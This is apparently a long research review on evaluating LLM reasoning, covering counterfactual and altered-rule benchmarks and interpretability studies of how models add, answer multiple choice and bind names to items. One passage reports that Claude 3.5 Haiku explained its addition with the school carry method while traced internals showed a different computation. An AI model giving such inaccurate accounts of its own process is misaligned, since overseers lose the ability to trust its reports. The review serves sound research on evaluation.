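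But every part of the bill grows in proportion to the number of trays, so dividing $353.88 by 6 and multiplying by 11 also gives $648.78, without using the price, the discount or the fee. A flat fee of $3 for the whole order would have prevented this shortcut. Six trays would still have cost $353.88, but 11 would have cost $646.28, so scaling would have given an answer $2.50 too high.

Vashishtha and colleagues checked that changing the hidden value changes the final answer in each problem. Ravi's order passes this check because a higher fee raises the cost of 11 trays. But it raises the cost of six trays in the same proportion, so scaling still works. Some of the researchers' problems have flat fees, and scaling fails on those. A further check would be to run simple rules such as scaling on every item and remove the items they solve.

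### Learning the template

Models can also take a shortcut when many items share a template. Vashishtha and colleagues generated their programs from a small number of templates, then trained models only on the short if–else programs. They used supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, and reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct final answers. The table shows exact-match scores for Qwen2.5 7B when the hidden values were not revealed.

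| Test programs | Before training (%) | Supervised fine-tuning (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short if–else | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Long if–else | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden values | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

After fine-tuning, the model's score on short if-else programs more than quadrupled, while its score on while loops fell slightly. Testing it only on new programs from the familiar templates would have greatly overestimated how well it infers hidden values. The model trained with reinforcement learning generalized better, including to the word problems, but still failed on more than 90% of the loops. Some of those failures were probably mistakes in running the loop rather than in reasoning about r, because the written solutions often followed the right plan but miscalculated.

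Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini read each solution and grade its plan. Solutions that worked backward from the observed output to r got the highest grade, while those that tried every possible r without first using the observed output to narrow them down got the lowest. But trying every value is a valid way to infer r when there are only seven candidates, so a low planning grade doesn't always mean that the model skipped that first step.

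### Made-up names and balanced answers

A model can also answer some "what if" questions from memory. For example, if the question is whether a house would have burned down without the lightning strike, a model may answer from what it has read about lightning. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, prevent this by giving explicit rules about things with made-up names. One item has these rules:

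- Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk.
- Plog occurs if Druk does not.
- Plog causes Skrim.
- Zimb occurs if either Skrim or Druk does.
- Zimb causes Yurd, and Yurd causes Wrox.

The question is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv and Splee. It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and leads to Wrox through Skrim, Zimb and Yurd. "No" is tempting because Nuv starts the chain. In one published transcript, a model answers "no" after overlooking that Plog depends on the absence of Druk.

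CounterBench has 1,200 such questions, each with five to nine events. Half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no" within each question type and level of difficulty. A model that always says "yes" therefore scores 50%, whereas it would score 80% on a test where 80% of the correct answers were "yes". GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five question types.

Most models Chen and colleagues tested scored close to 50% when asked directly. GPT-4o got 52.8%, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got 68.0%. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, which took them four hours.

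These low scores depend as much on the prompt as on the models. GPT-4o reached 75.8% when the prompt told it to list the causal links and work through them in order, and 89.4% with a more detailed procedure and worked examples that Chen and colleagues designed. GPT-4o could therefore solve most of the questions when the prompt laid out the steps. It is less clear how much of that gain would carry over to problems unlike the examples, since the examples also show the format of the task.

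The near-chance results from 2025 no longer describe leading models. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested six newer models on CounterBench, and all scored between 76.7% and 85.7%, well above chance. Some of these percentages don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,200, so the researchers may have left out some questions or averaged several runs.

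Made-up names prevent a model from relying on remembered facts, and balanced answers expose a model that always gives the same answer. Even with both, a model could still rely on remembered patterns or a cue in the wording. In the Wrox item, for example, the rules contain one negation and the answer is "yes". If negations usually went with "yes" across the dataset, a model could use that cue instead of tracing the chain. Researchers could check for this by measuring how well negations alone predict the answers.

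The Wrox item also doesn't require Pearl's first step, because the stated rules and the two changed conditions determine the answer. One CounterBench question type adds an observation, but in Chen and colleagues' example, the observation directly states the value the solver needs. Such items test whether a model can follow a changed condition through a chain of rules, but unlike the programs with a hidden r, they don't test whether it can infer hidden circumstances.

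### Questions without a fixed answer

All these tasks protect against shortcuts by controlling the rules and the correct answer. Many "what if" questions outside research have no fixed rules or single correct answer. Wang, Du and colleagues collected 220 of them in WhatIfBench, covering science, history and society. One asks what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Several answers could be reasonable, so a model can't succeed by guessing "yes" or recognizing a template. But the researchers have to grade an explanation instead of checking a result.

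GPT-5.4 grades each answer in two ways. For the first score, it breaks the answer into claims and causal links, then checks whether the text clearly supports each link. The score is the share of links that pass. For the second, it rates the answer against criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer is consistent with the changed condition and explains the important mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two.

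| Model | WhatIfBench | CounterBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 76.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 80.0 |

WhatIfBench reports a grader's scores rather than the percentage of questions answered correctly, so its lower numbers don't mean that its questions are harder. The models' rankings are more informative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked first on CounterBench and fourth on WhatIfBench, so following explicit rules and explaining an open-ended scenario seem to be partly different skills.

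Wang, Du and colleagues tested some ways of getting a good grade without a good answer. An answer that only rephrased the question scored 6 out of 100, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its score by less than a point. Replacing the grader with Claude Sonnet 5 did not change the ranking of the models. The automatic grades had a correlation of 0.83 with human grades, compared with 0.94 between human graders.

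The grading is weakest at checking whether an explanation is true. The first score measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, and Wang, Du and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish whether those links would hold in the real world. For example, an answer could claim that more bookshops would have stayed open without smartphones because people would have read more on trains. That link would pass if it were stated explicitly, even if it were false.

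## Do tasks with altered rules separate reasoning from recall?

Altered-rule tasks are easy to grade because each item has a single correct answer. The researcher takes a task that models do well, keeps the procedure and changes one convention. A model that has only memorised the usual answers should then get the new ones wrong. Researchers therefore often interpret a large drop in accuracy as a sign of recall, but a drop can have other causes.

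### Addition in base 9

Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column that reaches nine produces a carry. In 27 + 62, the ones digits add up to nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The tens digits and the carry also add up to nine, which makes the answer 100. The same procedure in base 10 gives 89.

The sum 12 + 34 is a much weaker test, because no column reaches nine and the answer is 46 in both bases.

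| What the solver does | 27 + 62 | 12 + 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds in base 9 | 100 | 46 |
| Ignores the new rule and adds in base 10 | 89 | 46 |
| Adds in base 9 but drops every carry | 80 | 46 |
| Adds in base 10, then converts the sum to base 9 | 108 | 51 |

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave four models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of several bases. Outside base 10, they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so every base-9 sum involves a carry, while only some base-10 sums do. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got all 1,000 base-10 sums right, including those with carries, but only 23.4% of the base-9 sums, so carrying alone can't explain the gap.

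A model might also fail because it doesn't understand the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked each model which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 was right 90% of the time, so it could usually carry correctly.

Two other models, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM-2, scored 47.5% and 53.5% on this check. Half of its questions used numbers ending in 0, where the base makes no difference, so a model that ignored the base would score 50%. They got 0.2% and 2.2% of the base-9 sums right, possibly because they ignored the instruction to use base 9.

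### GPT-4 under other altered rules

Addition was one of 11 tasks. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on six of them when it was prompted to think step by step. The last column gives its score on the check of whether it understood the altered rule.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule (%) | Altered rule (%) | Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
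| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Reversed rule for the number on each card | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Locating objects in a room | Compass directions turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

GPT-4 usually understood the rule but often failed to apply it. Its chess score was barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

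GPT-4 also did better when the altered rule was a common one. Answering directly, it got 82.3% of the sums right in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, which are both common in computing. In bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer, it got 23.4% and 38.4%. Bases 8 and 9 require the same steps, so the difficulty of the procedure doesn't easily explain the gap between them. That gap is better evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar material than the drop from base 10 alone.

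However, GPT-4 could do much of the base-9 procedure when given examples. Its score rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt. They also found that performance under the usual and altered rules tended to rise and fall together, and concluded that reasoning and recall can coexist in the same model.

These models all date from 2023, so their scores don't show what current models can do in base 9. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, on a task similar to the last one in the table. The models were given logical arguments whose content either matched or contradicted what they had learned. Average accuracy was 72% when the content matched and 58% when it didn't. This 14-point gap is close to the 16 points GPT-4 lost on Wu and colleagues' logic task, although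 the two studies used different arguments.

Longer chains of reasoning didn't widen the gap, but two kinds of argument involving negation produced gaps of more than 30 points. The average gap shrank to 7 points when the prompt began with a question about whether the conclusion was believable. One extra question is unlikely to have taught the models logic, so about half the gap probably came from conflicts with the models' prior knowledge, and the question reduced the effect of those conflicts.

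### Analogies in a reordered alphabet

The longest dispute over altered rules concerns letter-string analogies. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", most people say that "i j k l" becomes "i j k m". In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average score of 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems.

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) suspected that GPT-3 was reciting training data. They changed the alphabet and used steps of two letters instead of one. They also tested people, but only to confirm that the new problems were valid.

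*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) focuses on comparing models with people. In one of its alphabets, b and u swap places, so v follows b. The string "r s t b" should then become "r s t v", whereas the ordinary alphabet would give "r s t c". As with the sums, not every problem shows which rule the solver used. The paper's example prompt for this alphabet asks about "i j k l", which becomes "i j k m" in both alphabets.

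Researchers reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a list of symbols. They gave 14 problems to each of 263 people and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same material. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed high with both kinds of unfamiliar alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On harder problems, such as those that also reversed the letters or added distracting ones, both people and models did poorly, even with the ordinary alphabet.

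Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's work. They argued that a reordered alphabet requires a solver to work out each letter's position in a list. Language models were known to count badly, so a model might fail the task even if it could reason by analogy.

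To test this, they gave 99 people six problems each with steps of one letter, and another 97 people six problems each with steps of two. GPT-4 did significantly worse than people on 600 of these problems. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people on 120 problems. If there were no true difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.496). The model used the code it wrote only to find the letters' positions.

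But the two versions differed in more than access to code. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first, so some or all of the improvement may have come from working in steps. The test also had only 120 problems, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the version with code and people.

Counting also seems less important when the step is one letter, because a solver can find b in the printed alphabet and read the next letter. In a check by Lewis and Mitchell, the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one. But the problems also require noticing how the letters in a string are related, so a model could pass this check and still have trouble with positions.

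Lewis and Mitchell's other experiments are harder to explain by counting letters. In one, the solver fills in the missing cell of a grid of digits. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the missing cell from the bottom right to a random position, people did as well as before but the models did much worse. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models. In a third task, matching stories, the order of the possible answers affected the models' choices but not people's.

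There is also some doubt about what counts as a failure. Someone could read the change from "a b c d" to "a b c e" as "replace the last letter with e" and answer "i j k e". Webb and colleagues counted 46% of GPT-4's errors as following a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

The two sides' results are compatible. Lewis and Mitchell show that these models' success depended on features of the problems that hardly affected people's performance. Webb and colleagues show that a model can fail on a reordered alphabet and still be able to make the analogy. Both sides tested models that are now old, and none were trained specifically to reason.

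### The same questions about invented things

A reordered alphabet may make a problem harder as well as less familiar. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tried to change only familiarity. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every article with invented people, places, dates and quantities.

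The replacements had to preserve the logic of the text. For example, if 14 casualties consisted of nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. The order of events had to stay the same too, so each question required the same steps in every version.

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, every model did significantly worse with the invented versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 95.7% on all questions about the real articles and 92.3% on the invented ones, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. Increasing the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, didn't close the gap between its scores on real and invented articles.

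Reading difficulty does not seem to be the main cause of the lower scores on the invented text. Some questions have the same answer in both versions, and only three of the nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions of this kind. If the invented text were mainly harder to read, these scores should have fallen more consistently.

Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether the models were answering from memory. They measured a shortcut rate, the share of wrong answers to the invented version that match the correct answer to the real one. This rate ranged from 1.0% to 3.2% for reasoning questions. They conclude that familiarity helps models reason, but that models rarely fail by repeating a memorised answer.

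The shortcut rate could miss a lot of recall because it includes only wrong answers to invented versions. A model that remembers the answer to a question about the real Apollo program gets that question right, so recall could raise the scores on real articles and produce the gap without affecting the shortcut rate. The invented version also replaces all the names, which leaves little to remind the model of the original. And a model that remembered a real date and used it in a calculation would give a wrong answer that didn't match the original one.

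Partly replaced articles are more likely to trigger such memories, because they put familiar names next to changed facts. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose toward half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. Conflicting knowledge therefore seems to cause errors beyond those caused by unfamiliar names.

### Inside a model that adds one too many

All these studies infer a model's method from its answers. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) also examined a model's internal state while it followed an altered rule. The prompts contain examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by a new sum such as 3 + 3. A model that follows the examples should answer 7, while one that uses ordinary addition should answer 6.

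All six models tested learned the pattern to some extent, and more examples always helped. Meta's Llama-3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples. The correct answer never appeared among the examples' answers, so the models couldn't copy it from there.

Ye and colleagues then used counterfactual pairs to look for the extra step in Gemma-2 9B. The base input contained the off-by-one examples, and the counterfactual input contained the same sums with ordinary answers. (Their paper instead uses "base" for the ordinary prompt.) They copied the outputs of six attention heads from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run. Accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Copying the outputs of six randomly chosen heads had little effect.

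This swap alone doesn't show that the heads carry the instruction to add one, because moving an already computed 6 from the ordinary run would have the same effect. To distinguish these possibilities, Ye and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added the heads' outputs to a prompt of the form "2 = 2, 3 =", where the expected answer is 3, and repeated this for each digit. The combined effect of the six heads and three weaker ones was to favor the number one higher than the input, whereas a single computed answer should have made the model favor the same number every time. Individual heads contributed different parts of this effect. For example, one favored the next number, and another made the original number less likely.

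Gemma-2 9B therefore seems to work out the ordinary sum first and then adjust it. This makes the contrast between reasoning and recall less clear, because the model applies the new rule by building on the old one. Whether it recalls or calculates the ordinary sum is a separate question. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit doesn't fully reproduce the model's behavior, and they studied only tasks that involve a similar shift.

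One of these was addition in base 8. If the tens column doesn't overflow, the base-8 answer is 2 more than the base-10 answer when the ones digits add up to eight or more, and the same otherwise. For example, 25 + 16 is 41 in base 10 and 43 in base 8.

After 32 examples, Gemma-2 9B correctly kept the base-10 answer in 93% of the sums that needed no adjustment, but failed to adjust the digits correctly in more than 80% of the sums that needed it. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the same six heads, the model gave the base-10 answer every time.

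A test that included both kinds of sum would hide most of this failure. Of the 64 pairs of ones digits in base 8, 36 add to less than eight, so a model that ignored the new rule would get 56% of random sums right, as long as the tens column didn't overflow. At its measured rates, Gemma-2 9B would score just under 60%, which might look like partial mastery of base 8 even though the model had learned little of the rule.

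### People also do worse

Researchers can infer recall from a drop in performance only if they assume that a solver who understands the procedure would do about as well under the new rule. But in Webb and colleagues' experiment, people did significantly worse when the step was two letters instead of one. Joishy and colleagues also compare the gap they found in models to people's bias toward believable conclusions.

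Wu and colleagues expected people to do worse on altered rules under time pressure, but thought people could adapt with enough time. They didn't test people on their tasks. They also acknowledged that some altered tasks may be harder. For example, base-9 answers have more digits on average, and a musician naming a note from a melody in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step.

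Human scores on the same problems show how much harder the altered version is for people, so Lewis and Mitchell's results on the simplest problems are stronger evidence than a drop measured only in models. But even a drop that people don't share can have a cause other than recall. For example, a person can find a letter's position by pointing along the alphabet, while a model told to give only its answer has to work it out internally.

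The wrong answers are often more informative than the size of the drop in accuracy. Asked for 27 + 62 in base 9, a model that forgets to carry should answer 80, while one that adds in base 10 should answer 89. Counting answers like 89 would show how often the model failed because it used base 10. But an answer of 89 wouldn't show that the model had memorised the sum, because it could have calculated it.

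## Do models that answer correctly use the human method?

Researchers have used counterfactual pairs to look for human-readable methods inside models that mostly give right answers on two-digit addition, multiple-choice questions and keeping track of who has what. The results supported the proposed method well for multiple choice but poorly for addition. Models used a mix of methods to keep track of who has what.

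### The search for a carry

The hypothesis for addition is that the model carries, as people learn to do in school. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B at two token positions, the end of the second number and the end of the prompt. At each layer, they kept the score of the better position. The table shows IIA averaged over the layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last two rows come from *Programmable Semantic Interventions*.

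| What the swap replaces | Gemma-2 2B (%) | Llama-3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| A subspace found by DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| A learned selection of the vector's entries | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| A subspace found by PSI | 38 (46) | 52 (64) |
| A random subspace | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |

(Versions of the benchmark paper disagree on the carry scores. Muratore and Mathis quote the latest one because they could reproduce its figures from the released code.)

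In Gemma-2 2B, DAS was on average only five points better than a random swap. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance-level and report "only faint signs of success" in Llama-3.1 8B.

If a random swap in Llama changes almost nothing, its 26% score is the share of pairs whose answer should stay the same. Even if DAS got all of those pairs right, its 65% score at Llama's best layer means it also produced the predicted answer on at least 53% of the other pairs. On those pairs, the prediction is a specific wrong sum, such as 32 for 17 + 25, which a disrupted model would rarely produce by chance. Llama-3.1 8B therefore seems to represent something like a carry for many sums, though a model using the school method should score near 100%.

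The two models are hard to compare. Llama-3.1 8B answered 96% of the benchmark's addition questions correctly, while Gemma-2 2B answered 65%. They also tokenize numbers differently. Llama writes 42 as a single token, while Gemma writes each digit as a separate token, so it has to produce the 4 before the 2. Mueller and colleagues think this difference in tokenization probably explains the difference in IIA.

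The paper offers two explanations for the low scores. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store the carry in a non-linear form, which DAS can't isolate because it looks only for fixed directions in the hidden vector. For example, some recurrent networks distinguish the items in a list by the size of the stored values instead of their direction.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later open contest that used the same benchmark and is relevant to the second explanation. One team entered two methods for finding causal variables, and non-linear transformations of the hidden vector gave substantial improvements. But the public leaderboard had no entry for addition when Muratore and Mathis checked it, so nobody can yet tell from these results whether a non-linear search would find the carry.

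The DAS search may also have missed a better subspace. In Gemma-2 2B, learning which entries of the vector to swap reached 43% at the best layer, compared with 35% for DAS. Any selection of entries is also a subspace, so a DAS search over subspaces of the right size should have done at least as well. Mueller and colleagues say they didn't search exhaustively for the best settings.

### Adding without a carry

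Two studies of other models make the first explanation more plausible, because they describe ways to add without carrying. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

This works because a last digit and a good estimate are enough to determine the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five leaves only one candidate. The model doesn't have to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column.

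*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) gives a similar account of several open models, including Llama-3 8B, a close relative of the Llama model in the table. It describes many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result. One neuron might respond to sums between 40 and 50, and another to sums ending in 2. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and a correct answer of 42 gets the highest score because it fits many patterns. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics".

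*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found more orderly behavior. It used pairs of three-digit sums that shared one number while the other differed in every digit. The researchers identified a separate group of neurons for each digit of the answer, and swapping one group changed only that digit. However, they deliberately excluded every sum with a carry. Without carries, the columns don't affect each other, so the result can't show how a model handles sums with carries.

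Counterfactual pairs could help separate these accounts. Suppose the base input is 17 + 25, whose answer is 42, and the counterfactual input is 30 + 49, whose answer is 79. The two accounts predict different results for the same swap.

| What the swap moves | If the model adds digit by digit | If it combines an estimate with a last digit |
|---|---|---|
| The last digit of the answer | 49 | 39 |
| The tens digit, or the estimate | 72 | 82 |

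In the first row, the model's estimate is near 42 and the last digit is 9, so the nearest candidate is 39. In the second row, the estimate is near 79 and the last digit is 2, so the nearest candidate is 82. A rough estimate would make these results less clear, so the test would need many pairs. The original counterfactual input, 30 + 47, wouldn't work even with perfect estimates, because 77 is halfway between the candidates 72 and 82.

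When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method: it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The traced computation was different. A model can learn to explain addition from the many explanations in its training text, and it learns to add from being trained to predict the right digits, so the two skills need not match. Its description is therefore poor evidence of its method. (The tracing has its own limits, because Anthropic followed the computation through a simplified stand-in for the model.)

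Llama-3.1 8B does well by the weakest standard for "as a human would", since it gives the right answer to nearly all the sums. Mueller and colleagues can't judge the models by the second standard, the pattern of errors, because they discarded the sums that the models got wrong. Those errors could help distinguish between methods. Someone who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low, and only when the ones digits add up to ten or more, whereas someone who misjudges the size of the sum can be ten too high or too low on any sum.

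The strictest standard is whether the model uses the same intermediate variables as the school method. By that standard, the evidence is against Gemma-2 2B using the school method and mixed for Llama-3.1 8B. None of these studies gave the sums to people. Adults may also add by estimating and checking the last digit, so a model that doesn't compute a carry could still be closer to how some people add than the school method is.

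### Finding the option, then its letter

For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues proposed that a model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. The table shows IIA in the same form as before, for simple questions about the colors of objects and for easy school science questions. Random swaps scored 33% for the position in every row.

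| Model | Questions | Position, DAS (%) | Position, whole vector (%) | Letter, DAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Colors | 77 (93) | 44 (77) | 95 (97) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Colors | 77 (91) | 46 (68) | 94 (100) |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colors | 78 (100) | 49 (99) | 86 (95) |
| Gemma-2 2B | Science | 76 (88) | 43 (74) | 88 (94) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Science | 74 (84) | 47 (72) | 88 (99) |

(A copy of the paper from June 2025 gives DAS scores for the color questions that differ from these by up to four points.)

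The position is a more informative variable than the letter, which is just the finished answer. At the best layers, swapping the position gave the predicted answer in 84–100% of cases. The averages are lower partly because a layer can score well only if one of the two token positions holds the variable at that layer.

In four of the five rows, DAS did much better than swapping the whole vector, so it separated the position from other information in the same vector. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, swapping the whole vector scored 99% at the best layer. That layer seems to hold little else that affects the answer, so DAS had almost nothing to separate.

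The science questions extend the result to a task that needs outside knowledge. But the two-step account doesn't explain how a model finds the right option, which for a science question includes all the scientific knowledge it needs, because the high-level causal model just looks up the option's position. The position subspace also had much less influence when the options were labeled with digits, so the account may not cover every format.

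Both Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered all the color questions correctly, which satisfies the weakest standard. Mueller and colleagues again removed the wrong answers, so their results don't show whether the models' errors resemble people's. The models use the proposed intermediate variable, but it is less clear that people do. Someone asked about the color of coconuts could find the word "brown" and read the letter beside it without noticing that it was the second option. Finding out would take an experiment with people, which this study didn't include.

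### Testing a condition, then choosing a word

Other tasks seem to divide naturally into two steps. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They asked whether a model first tests the condition and then chooses the word in a separate step.

The base input has a number above 5, so the answer is "dog". Some of the counterfactual inputs reverse the rule, so large numbers give "cat" and small ones give "dog".

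| Counterfactual input | Its own answer | Expected output if the result of the test moves | Expected output if the answer moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, small number | cat | cat | cat |
| Reversed rule, large number | cat | dog | cat |
| Reversed rule, small number | dog | cat | dog |

In the last row, both prompts have the answer "dog", but moving the result of the test should make the model say "cat". Gemma-3 4B did so in 97–100% of cases when the researchers copied the hidden vector at the prompt's last token in layers 20 to 22. When they copied it at layer 23 instead, the output followed the copied answer. Of the 18 combinations of three models and six languages, 17 met the criteria the researchers had set in advance, and the other narrowly missed them.

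The result for the second step generalized less well. A learned subspace could switch "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly, with an IIA of 1.00, but it had almost no effect on a new pair, "fox" and "owl". Training it on two word pairs together didn't help with "fox" and "owl" either, so the subspace seems specific to the words it was trained on. By contrast, the position subspace for multiple choice still worked when the labels changed from uppercase to lowercase letters.

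These models compute whether the condition holds, as a person following the rule presumably would. Thavarasa and Sukumar found no sign of a general step that turns the result into a word, though they searched only certain layers and small subspaces. They did not compare the models with people.

### Three ways to remember who loves what

A model that reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" has to connect each person with the right food or drink. Earlier studies found that models do this by position: to answer "What does Tim love?", the model works out that Tim is in the fourth clause and retrieves the item from that clause. In Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, this is one of three possible mechanisms:

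- The positional mechanism stores the number of the clause and retrieves the item there.
- The lexical mechanism stores the name in the question, such as Tim, and retrieves the item connected to it.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, such as "tea", and follows it to that word in the text.

The lexical mechanism is probably closest to how most people would describe the task. The reflexive mechanism seems circular, since the model has to find the answer before it can point to it, but it makes more sense given that a language model reads from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden vectors at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", because "tea" comes later. So if the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't search for a "Tim" labeled with "tea". An earlier step has to produce a pointer to "Tim" for a later step to follow.

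All three mechanisms give the right answer on an ordinary question, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of inputs on which the mechanisms disagree. The base input is the sentence about Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim, followed by "What does Tim love?" The counterfactual input is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", followed by "What does Ann love?", and its answer is "pie".

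| What the swap moves | What it finds in the base input | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tim's item | tea |
| The position, which is second | The item in the second clause | jam |
| The name in the question, Ann | Ann's item | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | The word "pie" | pie |

The last prediction has a weakness, because "pie" is also the finished answer to the counterfactual input. The researchers therefore tested counterfactual answers that didn't occur in the base input, such as "cod". A copied answer should still make the model output "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have no target in the base input. The model didn't output "cod" when they swapped at the original layer, but it did when they swapped one layer later, so the earlier layer held a pointer and the later one held the answer. The second result also rules out the possibility that the model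 never outputs words that aren't in the text.

### How the mixture changes along the list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested Gemma-2 2B on lists of 20 clauses. The positional mechanism controlled the answer almost completely at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's outputs in the middle. Many of the other outputs in the middle were items from nearby clauses, as if the model encoded the position only roughly.

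The other two mechanisms compensated for this in the middle of the list. Each clause had three things to remember, and the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first, on the lexical mechanism when it was the last, and on both when it was the middle one. This fits the left-to-right explanation, since the lexical mechanism works only when the answer comes after the name or object given in the question.

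The researchers then wrote a high-level causal model that combines all three. It gives the item in clause $i$ the score

$$
Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}
$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve centered on the selected position, and its width $\sigma$ varies along the list. The other two terms each add a bonus to a single clause. The weights $w$ determine how much each mechanism counts.

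To fit the weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three clauses and averaged the model's output probabilities for each combination. They tested the formula on combinations they hadn't used for fitting. The table shows how similar the formula's predictions were to Gemma-2 2B's averaged probabilities, where 1 means identical.

| Version of the formula | Asked for the first thing | Asked for the second | Asked for the third |
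|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| An exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A rule that used only the exact position predicted the model's choices worse than giving every clause the same probability. The rule puts all the probability on one clause, so it predicts poorly whenever the model chooses a neighboring clause or follows another mechanism. Earlier studies had found strong evidence for this rule using lists of two or three clauses. Such short lists have almost no middle, so they couldn't show that the rule fails there.

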